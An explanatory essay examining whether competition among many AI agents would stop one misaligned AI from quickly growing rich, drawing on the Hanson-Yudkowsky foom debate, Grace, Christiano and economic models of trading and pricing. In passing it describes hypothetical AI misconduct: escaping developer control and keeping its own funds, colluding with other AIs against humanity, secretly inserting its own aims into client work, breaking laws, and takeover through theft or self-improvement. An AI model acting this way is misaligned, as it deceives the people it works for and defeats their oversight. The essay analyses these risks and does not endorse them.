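# Would competition among many AI agents stop a single misaligned AI from growing rich quickly?

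## What is the argument, and who makes it?

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In an example from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI that ends up wanting to make paperclips would have little to lose by trying to escape human control, since its developers would shut it down or modify it if it openly tried to make them. Many people worry that such a system could gather money and power until nobody could stop it. One reply comes from economics and applies to a world with a great many AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as trading, bargaining or completing paid jobs. In that world, an easy way of making money draws in other agents until little profit remains, so on this view one misaligned AI could not quickly outgrow the rest.

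Suppose an AI agent notices that a computer part sells for $10 on one online marketplace and $12 on another, where buyers will take 500 a day. It makes $1,000 a day by buying on the first and selling on the second. This is arbitrage, profiting from a price difference between things that should cost the same. If nobody else notices, this one price difference earns the agent $365,000 in a year, before costs.

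If a thousand equally able agents traded between the same two marketplaces, an even split of the $1,000 would give each a dollar a day. Each would probably earn less than that, because competition also narrows the price gap. One agent offers $10.10 to get the stock, and another asks $11.80 to win the customers. The bidding continues until the difference between the two prices roughly covers the cost of shipping the parts and running the agents. That eliminates the margin, which is what remains of the price of a sale or job after its costs.

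Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Many AI agents of similar ability exist at the same time.
2. They can see the same opportunities.
3. They can enter cheaply. Economists call this free entry: anyone who sees a profit can start competing for it at little cost.
4. They act as rivals, each trying to win the income for itself.
5. They face the same limits, such as the same laws and similar access to money and computing power.

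The conclusion is that no single agent earns much more than its peers. Its peers are the other AI agents, and the people and firms using AI, that compete with it for the same income.

All five conditions are needed. If only one agent can see the price gap, it keeps the $1,000. If trading requires a $10 million warehouse, most rivals stay out. If the thousand agents agree to leave the prices at $10 and $12, the group keeps its $1,000 a day, though each member still gets only a dollar. If 999 of them refuse to handle stolen parts, the remaining agent has no competition in that trade.

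An agent that does better than its peers must have an edge, which is an advantage in information, skill or speed that lets a trader earn more than the market return. The extra income is a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep someone in an activity. Rents usually exist because rivals cannot copy the earner's advantage. They shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technique from its discoverer to others by sale, copying, leaks or theft. The argument therefore claims that a misaligned AI would find few rents and would soon lose the ones it found. Much of its appeal is that none of its premises depends on what an agent wants. If the argument is right, it holds even if nobody knows which of the thousand agents is misaligned.

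### Earning little, growing slowly and doing no harm

This argument often combines three claims: that a misaligned AI would earn little, that it would grow no faster than its peers, and that it would therefore be harmless. These claims need to be assessed separately because the premises support some much more strongly than others.

The premises imply only that an agent earns about as much as the rest, which could still be a lot. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has done more than anyone to develop this line of thought, expects that the world economy may one day double every few months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes this prediction in order to dispute his wider view. An agent with average returns in such an economy would double its money just as fast, becoming rich in absolute terms while its share of the world's wealth stayed the same.

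The share depends on relative growth, which is how fast an agent's resources grow compared with everyone else's. A little arithmetic helps here. Let R be the agent's resources divided by everyone else's, and suppose that R multiplies by a factor k each year. The time the agent needs to draw level with the rest of the world put together is then

years to parity = ln(1/R) / ln(k)

An agent that starts with a millionth of what everyone else holds, and outgrows them by 10% a year, needs about 145 years to match their wealth. If R, the ratio of its wealth to theirs, doubles every year, it needs 20 years, and if R doubles every month, it needs 20 months. Growing rich quickly therefore requires a very large advantage that lasts through about twenty doublings, which is far more than a good month or a clever trade provides.

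Equal income does not guarantee equal growth, however, because an agent's resources grow only by what it keeps, and the five premises don't cover how much each agent keeps. If 999 of the thousand agents hand their daily dollar to owners who spend it, while the last has escaped its owner and reinvests everything, the last agent's share rises even though it has no edge over the others. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano encountered a version of this problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption, which resembles premises 2 and 5, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of influence. Christiano granted that AIs that care more about the distant future than people do may gain a one-time advantage from this, but held that it doesn't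 change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied in the comments that even a one-time advantage could lose humanity much of what the future might be worth. He added that people may be unable to copy a strategy they cannot understand, which is also a problem for premise 2.

The step to harmlessness is the weakest of the three, because a thousand AI agents can hold equal shares of wealth while the human share shrinks. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* accepts Hanson's premise of a peaceful world in which many organisations share ideas and no project runs away from the others, but still expects keeping biological humans alive to become a less and less profitable use of resources. Property rights would protect people only while they held, and the essay cites farming peoples who displaced nomads by force. Competition can also do harm directly. The research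 group AI Impacts gives a mild example in its *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*. Shoppers today are not very sensitive to exact prices, which leaves companies some room to treat their workers well. If AI tools compared products much better, companies might need the very lowest price to survive, and many workers would be worse off for quite small gains to customers.

Some people do defend the step. *The polarity problem* compares a future shaped by a single superintelligence with one shaped by several, through cooperation or conflict. It suggests that the second is likely to be safer because humans are less likely to lose power. This is a further argument, and showing that the $1,000 price gap would close does not establish its premises.

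### What a small system would need

The argument grew out of a 2008 debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog, about whether one AI project might suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, a scenario that they and others came to call "foom". Much depended on how many capable systems there would be at the critical moment. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay about the plans of the newly founded company OpenAI, argues that if AI moves slowly from below human ability to above it, the world will probably end up with many more or less equally advanced AIs, as premise 1 assumes. It adds that a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in ability, gives no such assurance, so premise 1 might fail in that case.

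Hanson returned to the question in August 2017 and set out what foom would require. He began with organisations such as firms, cities and nations, which are more powerful and smarter than most individuals but remain largely under control. Outsiders control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, without inspecting or approving their internal workings. If an organisation seems to harm people, they can sue it, stop dealing with it or shut it out of political coalitions. Hanson admitted that these methods sometimes fail, and that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next. But he saw no reason why these methods should stop working merely because an organisation contains an AI.

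They would stop working if a system that was small on a global scale quickly became more powerful than everyone else combined. In Hanson's account, a small team finds a change in its AI's architecture that makes the system much better. Together they quickly find several related improvements, while everyone else, including the other AI teams, improves much less. He also allowed for another route, in which ability leaps once a system passes some threshold of size. The system then outperforms the rest of the world combined in at least one key task. It might excel at theft, taking others' resources while protecting its own, or at innovation, above all in improving its own abilities. Either one lets it gather resources until it has in effect taken over. The whole process takes hours to months.

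Hanson argued that anyone who believes this story must believe that one small team can beat a world that is itself working hard to innovate, to steal and to protect itself from theft. They must believe this in addition to believing that machines will one day be far smarter than people, that this will happen soon, and that an economy of smart machines will grow much faster than today's. Those three claims could all be true with the gains spread over thousands of firms. By the arithmetic above, a system that starts with a millionth of everyone else's resources and catches up within three months has to double its relative size about every four and a half days.

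He had raised a similar objection to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Better software helps people write better software, but if people outside an AI project benefit from this nearly as much as those inside it, the project gains little advantage over the rest of the world. A project might keep its discoveries secret so that others cannot build on them, but it would then give up the revenue from selling them, which it could have used to grow.

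The 2017 post set out conditions but did not assess how likely they were. Hanson explains more fully why he thinks them unlikely in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. The question there is how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning whether progress arrives in a few large pieces or many small ones. He said that in every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations. He also pointed to the record of the best locomotive at any one time, where the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, did look to him like a lump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

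This is decent evidence about technology in general but rather thin evidence about AI, since citations and locomotives are quite different from systems that help to design their successors. Hanson also said in the interview that AI was probably at least a century away, a forecast that looks poor in 2026. He could still be right about how widely progress spreads, because progress can be very fast and still reach a dozen companies at nearly the same time.

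The question of how much one AI could earn also differs from Hanson's, which was what it would take to overpower the whole world. A misaligned AI could fall far short of that and still outgrow its peers for years, as successful young companies often do. So showing that foom is improbable doesn't settle how rich one agent might get.

### What greater ability would buy

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, came closer to the question of income. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) She starts from the claim that people owe most of their power to what their societies have accumulated. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, can order drinks from across the oceans. Within one society, someone twice as clever as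 everyone else gets a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted scientist, worked on it.

If that is right, an AI somewhat more able than a human would normally do best by selling its work, as people do, and most of the power it gained would come from its wages. But Grace observes that it may not be paid, because an AI does not need pay to do the work its developers trained it to do, and its owners would presumably keep the proceeds. In the opening example, whoever runs the agent would receive the $1,000 a day. She notes that an AI could still gain a little from the work itself. For example, an AI that writes advertisements could slip in material that furthers its own ends while still doing what the client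 asked.

The point about wages is strong for an AI that stays under its owner's control, but it doesn't depend on competition. An AI with no rivals would also stay poor if its owner kept the income. The point therefore offers little reassurance about an AI that has escaped and holds its own funds. Grace herself makes it conditional, saying there is less reason to expect AI systems to build up power if their income goes to their owners.

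She next argues that the AI would be competing against people with the latest AI tools, which keep improving. She wrote that an AI agent making art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using an image generator in late 2022. She expected agents to keep some advantages over people with tools, chiefly in brief, fast tasks where picking up a tool takes time, and in situations that change quickly. Trading involves a lot of both, so her point is less reassuring there if the competitors are people with software. For trading, the argument needs the stronger form of premise 1, in which the competitors are AI agents too.

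Grace also considers contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI may become extraordinarily good at these and still gain little, because if all sides can invest in getting better, nobody ends up better off than before. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, which leaves everything as it was, and much better advertisements soon meeting much better resistance. The same reasoning applies to the thousand agents and the price gap, and it holds only as long as the other side keeps up. Grace says AI systems could probably beat humans in such a contest, but could not get more out of it than was available to humans.

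More generally, Grace doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages such as money, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. By the rough estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is far from enough to take over. Differences in intelligence among humans may be a poor guide to the effects of much larger differences, and Grace does not present any of this as proof of safety. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

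### The main replies

Critics have attacked each of the five premises.

- The agents may not be rivals: Yudkowsky, in a passage that a commenter quotes in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and not with humanity, while Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, finds it implausible that all such systems would merge to defeat competition.
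- They may not need an agreement to stop competing, since tacit collusion keeps prices or profits above the competitive level without an explicit one.
- One agent may have a capability lead, a gap in ability that its peers need time to close, and how large such gaps will be is part of what Christiano and Yudkowsky have debated.
- An early lead may feed on itself: *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives everyone the same powerful AI and still expects the fastest-growing investor to absorb the others.
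- An agent may keep its method secret, so that its peers never see the opportunity.
- A misaligned AI may be willing to break the law and so earn returns that law-abiding peers leave alone.

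## Why would profits fall when many equally able agents compete?

The price gap on computer parts closed because a thousand agents were competing for the same $1,000. Economists have modeled this kind of competition in several ways, with rivals competing through effort, prices, quantities or information. Profit per agent falls in all of these models, but the number of rivals needed to lower it ranges from one in some models to a hundred in others.

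### A race for one prize

Suppose that some opportunity is worth V dollars to whichever agent finds it first. Every agent that looks for it spends c dollars on the search, whether or not it wins. If n equally able agents search, each has a one-in-n chance of winning, so each can expect to make

V/n − c

If a prize is worth $1,000 and each search costs $10, a lone searcher makes $990. Twenty equally able searchers can expect to make $40 each, and a hundred can expect only to break even. One more entrant would expect to lose about ten cents, so it stays out. Entry therefore stops when the number of searchers is near the value of the prize divided by the cost of a search.

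The group has then spent $1,000 looking for a $1,000 prize. Cheaper searching doesn't help the agents if there are enough of them. If the cost falls to $1, a thousand agents enter, and together they again spend $1,000.

An agent can get ahead by luck even when its expected profit is zero. In each race the winner makes $990 and the other ninety-nine agents lose $10 each. After 1,000 races, a typical agent has spent $10,000 and won about ten prizes, but roughly one agent in seventy has won eighteen or more and is at least $8,000 ahead. Luck matters less over more races, and after 100,000 an agent's total winnings will typically be within about 3% of what it has spent. A misaligned AI could therefore make money through luck, but it could not rely on doing so.

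In financial markets, much of the entry cost is spending on speed. When public news changes what an asset is worth, every standing offer to trade at the old price goes stale, and the fastest trader can take it. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes an analysis by Eric Budish and colleagues that treats this race as a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that stays slow loses money to a fast rival, but if both firms invest in speed, both pay for it and neither gets ahead. A firm that makes its living by quoting prices has to join the race or leave the business, whereas an agent can stay out of the search for a prize and lose nothing.

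### Competition between sellers

Most income comes from selling something. Suppose that translating a contract costs an AI agent $60 in computing, and that clients will pay up to $100. An agent with no competitors charges $100 and keeps $40. If a second agent does equally good work, the two would share the clients at $100, but either could win all of them by charging $99. The other would then charge $98, and so on down to $60, below which they would lose money.

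Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who wrote about it in 1883. Two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit, and adding more does not lower the price further. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) applies the same logic to market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share. If at least two of them have the same information and bid against each other, their profits fall to zero.

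The result depends heavily on the two products being interchangeable. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used a pricing game in which a firm that raises its price above its rival's loses customers gradually rather than all at once. When each firm sets its best price given the other's, both charge about 47% more than cost. Copies of one AI model offering the same translation are close to Bertrand's case. An agent whose clients know and trust it is closer to Tran and Yu's game, even if its work is no better.

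Sellers may also commit themselves to a quantity before they know the price. An agent might rent a fixed amount of computing for a month, for example, and then sell whatever it produces. Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of competition in the 1830s. Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is the total amount on sale, and let c now stand for the cost of making one unit. An agent that sells q units while its rivals together sell X earns

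(a − b(q + X) − c) × q

This is largest when a − c − bX − 2bq = 0. If all n sellers are alike, X equals (n − 1)q, and solving for q gives (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). The price then exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives the profit of each seller:

(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

The table shows what happens when a − c is $100 and b is 1. The last column gives the customers' gain, which is the most they would have paid for what they bought minus what they did pay.

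| Sellers | Price above unit cost | Profit of each | Profit of all together | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| 2 | $33.33 | $1,111 | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| 10 | $9.09 | $83 | $826 | $4,132 |
| 100 | $0.99 | $0.98 | $98 | $4,901 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $10 | $4,990 |

Each of a hundred sellers makes less than a dollar, rather than the $25 that an equal split of $2,500 would give, because competition also shrinks the total profit. Selling an extra unit lowers the price of every unit. A lone seller bears all of that loss, but an agent with a hundredth of the market bears only a hundredth of it, so each agent sells more than is good for the group. Ten agents that together sold only as much as a lone seller would could make $250 each instead of $83, which gives them a reason to collude.

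Sellers can charge more than their unit cost and still make little profit if they also have to pay to enter the market. Suppose that entry costs $10. With thirty sellers, each earns $10.41 before paying that cost, but a thirty-first would bring everyone down to $9.77, so entry stops at thirty. The price is then still $3.23 above the unit cost, but each agent's total profit after the entry cost is only 41 cents.

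### Trading on private information

So far every agent could see the opportunity. In financial markets, the opportunity is often information that other traders lack, and trading on it tends to reveal it. Kyle built the standard model of this, in which one trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Kyle calls this trader the insider, but the information can be legally obtained, so an AI agent that had worked out a company's sales from shipping records would qualify. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random, regardless of the share's value. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best guess of the share's value given that total, so on average they break even.

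Say the share trades at $50 and the insider knows it is worth $52. The market makers know that the price is typically off by about $2, but not in which direction, and the noise traders' net orders typically come to about 1,000 shares. With only one round of trading, Kyle's formulas imply that each share ordered moves the price by a tenth of a cent. The insider does best by ordering 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $51 on average and earns $1 a share, or $1,000. An order for 2,000 shares would push the price to $52 and leave no profit.

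With many rounds, the insider can spread its trading over small orders that the market makers cannot tell apart from noise trades. Its information enters the price at a steady rate until the price reaches $52 at the close. When trading is continuous, the insider's expected profit is exactly double that of the single round, or about $2,000 here, and all of it comes from the noise traders.

If n traders all know about the $52, each orders v/(λ(n + 1)) shares in a single round, according to Tran and Yu, where v is the gap between the true value and the starting price and λ is the amount by which one share moves the price. This is the same as Cournot's quantity, with v in place of a − c and λ in place of b. In the example, two traders make a combined profit of about $943, ten make a combined $575, and a hundred make a combined $198, or $2 each. Total profit falls more slowly than in the table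 above, because market makers who expect many informed traders move the price less for each share ordered.

A single rival therefore reduces a trader's profit very little when there is only one round, but eliminates nearly all of it over a whole day of trading. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models a market with many rounds in which two or more traders have the same information. In the model, the traders compete aggressively, and prices quickly reveal most of what they know. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, prices reveal all of it immediately.

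A lone insider can wait to trade because nobody else will use its information in the meantime. When there is a rival, any trader that waits finds that the price has already moved. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) describes each trader as trying to beat the others to the market. But the opening moments of the day contain few noise trades to hide among. If two traders did all their business in the first of a hundred equal rounds, they would make about $94 between them, compared with nearly $2,000 for a patient trader on its own. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) notes that traders who dislike risk rush even more, since waiting exposes them to further swings in the price.

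This is probably finance theory's best support for the claim that a misaligned AI would not grow rich by trading, and it requires only one rival.

But this holds only if that rival knows the same thing. In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) gave each trader a separate, imperfect estimate of the share's value. Each could then learn about the others' estimates by watching the orders come in. They found that the traders' profits, and how much prices reveal, depend significantly on how closely the estimates agree at the start.

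Two AI agents might estimate a retailer's sales, one from satellite photographs of its car parks and the other from card payments. An agent that trades heavily reveals part of what it knows. Its rival learns more from this than the market makers do, because the rival can subtract its own order from the total and combine what it learns with its own estimate. Each agent would therefore prefer the other to trade first. Vives describes the result as a waiting game, and reports that in the simulated examples prices revealed less when the traders' estimates had less in common.

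Towards the end of trading, one agent may even want to buy while the other wants to sell. By then the market makers have learned roughly the average of the two agents' estimates, and the price is close to that average. An agent whose own estimate is higher can infer that the other's is lower, so neither is in a hurry to trade on its remaining private information.

Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the continuous version of this model and found that, from some date onwards, prices are less accurate with several differently informed traders than with only one. This counts somewhat against the competition argument. More recently, *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (2026) proved that the version with separate rounds has an equilibrium for any number of rounds and two or more traders, provided that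 the traders' estimates are neither identical nor as opposed as they can be. The proof supports the model better than simulated examples could, but it doesn't show how large the profits are.

A thousand copies of one AI reading the same news would be like the traders in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model, and would rush to trade. If each copy had access to a different company's private data, they would be like the traders in Foster and Viswanathan's model, even though they would be just as able as before. Equal ability (premise 1 of the argument) therefore matters much less here than a shared view of the opportunities (premise 2).

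### Why some profit remains

If competition made prices perfectly accurate, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Prices would then be inaccurate, and research would become profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) model this puzzle in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Traders can pay c dollars to learn something about an asset's return, or pay nothing and infer what they can from its price. Random changes in the asset's supply also affect the price, so it reveals only part of what the informed traders know.

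As more traders pay, the advantage of paying shrinks for two reasons. The price gives more away to those who didn't pay, and there are fewer of those left to profit from. Traders keep switching until paying and not paying are equally attractive. At that point, the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price still fails to reveal is

(e^(2rc) − 1) / h

where r measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and h compares how much of the asset's variation a trader can learn about with how much nobody can know in advance. If the two are equal, h is 1. When rc is 0.05, prices leave about 10.5% of the information unrevealed. If research becomes ten times cheaper, so that rc is 0.005, they leave about 1%.

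The formula contains no term for the amount of noise. More noise makes research more profitable at first, but this attracts more informed traders, who in this model keep entering until prices are exactly as informative as before. So a misaligned AI could not expect a better return on its research by moving to a noisier market, as long as others could enter that market too.

Competition therefore pushes returns down towards the cost of finding the opportunity, not to zero, as in the race for a prize, where a hundred searchers each recovered their $10. An agent in this position can pay for its own computing but has nothing left over to grow with. However, the minimum return depends on what the last entrant pays. If one agent could run a $10 search for $2, it would keep $8 a race on average while everyone else broke even.

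AI makes many kinds of research cheaper, so the model implies smaller trading profits for everyone who pays the going rate for that research. But AI may not make all research cheap. Reading every company report in the world may soon cost almost nothing, while finding out whether a new drug works still requires a trial.

### Where the lost profit goes

Much of the lost profit goes to customers. In the Cournot example, moving from one seller to a hundred costs the sellers $2,402 and gains the customers $3,651. Customers gain more than sellers lose because a lone seller's high price drives away people who would have paid at least what the product costs to make. A hundred sellers serve nearly all of them. In the single round of share trading, the noise traders benefit, losing $1,000 to one informed trader but only $198 in total to a hundred.

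Some of the lost profit may go to platforms instead. Suppose the marketplace where the computer parts sell for $12 is the only way to reach those buyers. It can charge the selling agents $1.50 a part, or $750 a day on 500 parts. The agents will pay because rivals would replace them if they refused, and they will compete for the remaining 50 cents. The marketplace can do this only while it has no close competitor. Two identical marketplaces would undercut each other's fees, just as the two translators undercut each other's prices.

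The remainder pays for what the agents use to compete. When a hundred agents spend $1,000 looking for one prize and computing power is plentiful, the money pays for electricity and worn-out chips, and nobody is much better off. Aldridge calls the race for trading speed socially wasteful for this kind of reason. Suppose instead that computing power is scarce, with only enough for fifty searches. Each search is then worth $20 on average, so the agents bid its price up from $10 to $20. The agents still make no profit, but the owner of the computers collects an extra $500.

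So competition would reduce the profits of a misaligned AI that only trades or sells its work, while one that owned the marketplace or the computers would profit from that competition. Buying these assets wouldn't give the AI much advantage if others can foresee the same profits. Anyone selling a data centre will ask a price that already includes the income they expect from it, so the buyer gets an ordinary return. The AI would earn more than that only if it foresaw the shortage of computers before the seller did, or if it got hold of the computers without paying the full price.

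### What each result needs

| Result | Conditions | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Race for one prize | Anyone can enter; all have the same chance; entrants can judge how many others are searching | With entry limited to 20 agents, each keeps $40 on average; if 200 enter by mistake, each loses $5 |
| Price competition | Products are interchangeable; buyers compare prices; each seller can serve every buyer; sellers do not hold back for fear of retaliation | Prices stay above cost |
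| Quantity competition | Sellers choose their quantities independently, and there are many of them | Two sellers still earn $1,111 each |
| Traders with shared information | At least two traders know the same thing; they act as rivals; trading rounds are frequent | A lone trader is patient, and traders who know different things may wait for one another |
| Costly information | Anyone can pay the same cost to become informed; something blurs the price | Whoever can learn the same thing more cheaply, or learn what others cannot, keeps a profit |

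Equally able sellers may have no reason to cut prices if none of them can serve every buyer. If a hundred clients will each pay $100 for a translation and each of two agents can handle only fifty, both are fully booked at $100 and neither gains by cutting its price. Human professionals normally have limits like this. An AI agent can run as many copies of itself as it has computing power for, so it may be better able than a person to serve every buyer, but only while computing power is easy to get.

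Kyle's model, in which an insider trades patiently, assumes that the information arrives once and stays valuable until the close. Vives describes a later model in which an insider with no rivals receives new information in every period. As trading becomes more frequent, that insider reveals what it knows faster. Quick trading alone therefore doesn't show that several agents share the same private information.

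Most of these results also describe a market after the rivals have arrived and don't cover how long that takes. In the Cournot example, suppose the profits in the table are monthly, one agent discovers the market, and one new seller joins each month. The discoverer makes $2,500 in the first month, $1,111 in the second and $625 in the third. Even if the market lasts forever, the discoverer makes only about $6,450 in total. If a new seller joins once a year instead, the total is twelve times as large, about $77,400, including $30,000 in the first year.

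## How quickly do trading edges disappear?

In the Cournot example, the discoverer of a market made twelve times as much when a new rival joined every year instead of every month. Financial markets are useful for measuring how fast rivals actually arrive, because they leave detailed records of prices and trades. Most of this evidence comes from competition among people and fairly simple programs. St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (2026) that even in late 2026, human traders thought trading agents were a long way off, partly because an agent might go rogue. Past figures therefore probably overstate how long an edge would last in a market full of equally able AI agents.

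### Edges that last for years

Finance researchers have found many facts about companies that seem to predict which shares will do best over the coming months. For example, shares that have done well recently tend to keep doing well for a while. Any fund can trade on such a finding once a journal publishes it, so publication is a fairly good test of what happens when everyone can see an opportunity.

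McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, ran this test on 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they ranked shares and calculated the return from buying the top fifth and selling short the bottom fifth. (To sell a share short is to borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less.)

| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
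|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
| From the end of those years to publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% |

In a regression comparing each predictor with its own earlier record, returns were 26% below the original level between the end of the study and publication, and 58% below it after publication.

Some of this fall comes from coincidence rather than competition, because researchers who search through enough data will find chance patterns that stop working in new data. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that coincidence can explain, since some traders probably learned of the findings before publication. At least 32 percentage points would then be due to traders acting on the published research. Trading in the relevant shares also rose after publication, and short sellers concentrated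 more on the shares with the lowest predicted returns.

About two-fifths of the original return remained, on average, over the thirteen years after publication. It held up best in portfolios of shares that are hard to trade in large amounts, or whose prices swing for reasons specific to the company, which makes it costly or risky for rivals to correct the mispricing. Some of the remaining return may also be a reward for bearing risk, which publicity would not remove. So rivals could see these opportunities (premise 2 of the argument) but could not always take them cheaply (premise 3).

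A return of 0.582% a month would not have made anyone rich quickly. Even with no trading costs, money doubles in about ten years at that rate, and twenty doublings take two centuries. A trader could have done better by combining many predictors. Their returns were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.033, so a mixture would have been much steadier than any single predictor and therefore safer to magnify with borrowed money.

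### Edges that last for days

Other edges come from understanding the news better than the market does. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American shares and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the later price movements. Prices reacted before anyone reading the headline could trade, but then drifted in the same direction for up to two days. Buying the shares with good news and shorting those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% on the first trading day, before costs.

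Compounded for a year, that would more than double a trader's money. But the strategy takes four trades a day to open and close two positions, so a cost of 0.085% per trade would eliminate the gain. The drift was strongest in the shares of small companies, which are often expensive to trade. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit from the drift.

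Share prices drifted little after earnings reports or clinical trial results, which investors understood almost at once. They drifted more after news that company insiders had bought or sold shares, or after presentations at specialist conferences. The edge seems to have lasted longer when the news took more judgement to interpret.

The strategy also performed worse over time. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return varies, was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang think investors may have been adopting language models and reducing the drift by trading on it. They call this evidence suggestive and say changing market conditions could also have contributed.

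The timing fits their explanation less well than it first appears. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the largest drop in the ratio happened before most investors could have used either. Some funds were already adopting earlier models in 2022, which might account for part of the drop. The figures for short periods are also noisy. A Sharpe ratio measured over a single quarter has a standard error of about 2, and one measured over five months has one of about 1.5. The overall decline is probably real, but it's hard to say how large it was or how much of it AI caused.

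### Edges that last for seconds or less

The prices of a share index fund and a futures contract on the same index move together over a minute, but not over a few microseconds. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that continuous trading therefore mechanically creates price gaps between closely linked instruments all day, every day. Aldridge, who recounts their argument, also describes later measurements by Matteo Aquilina and colleagues, based on London Stock Exchange message records that include orders that arrived too late to trade. They found that races to reach the same price were frequent, lasted microseconds and made up a substantial share of all trading.

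Competition seems to have raised the speed needed to close price gaps first without removing the income from closing them. The gaps keep appearing, and the London data show that firms could still make money from them after years of investment in speed. But that income is before the cost of being fast. In the model of Budish and colleagues, every firm pays for speed and competition removes the extra profit. An agent that only matched the fastest firms would earn roughly enough to pay for its equipment, although one that was clearly faster than all of them could do much better.

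Adding more agents would not remove this prize, because it comes from the trading rules, but changing the rules could. If an exchange collected orders over a short interval and then executed them all at one price, arriving a microsecond earlier would be worth nothing. Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in 2020, when it replaced frequent auctions of this kind with continuous trading. In the study that Aldridge cites, prices then became more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in smaller shares.

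Prediction markets, where customers buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, provide a more public record of fast arbitrage. Polymarket, for example, settles trades on a public blockchain. In a three-candidate election on Polymarket, each candidate has a YES contract, and exactly one of the three will pay out. If all three together cost 97 cents, a trader who buys the set is certain to make 3 cents.

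*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from such gaps between April 2024 and April 2025. The most successful account made $2.0 million in about 4,000 transactions, or roughly $500 per transaction. The top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total.

This is probably far too high an estimate of riskless profit. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases up to about an hour apart as parts of the same arbitrage trade. Someone who buys YES at noon and NO at 12:25, after the price has moved, may just have made a good bet. They also counted trades that left out the unlikely outcomes, and estimated what the missing contracts would have cost.

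*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used stricter rules. It counted a trade only if the trader assembled a complete set within ten minutes, or bought the contracts within about ten seconds of using a Polymarket tool that converts certain sets of NO contracts into cash and YES contracts. It found $291,424 of arbitrage over the same year, about 1% of the $29 million that Saguillo and colleagues attributed to gaps between mutually exclusive outcomes. The strict rules will have missed some arbitrage, but the riskless total is probably much closer to $291,424 than to $29 million.

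Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million in arbitrage profit over their whole sample, nearly all of it from conversions. Ten addresses made about three-quarters of the conversion profit. They excluded another $381,748 that three addresses made within seven minutes in December 2025, because it looked more like a coordinated transfer than ordinary arbitrage.

The median profit on a Polymarket conversion halved roughly every five months. It was about $1 up to July 2024, about 20 cents from late 2024 through 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues consider this decline consistent with growing competition, but note that the mix of markets and the amount of trading also changed.

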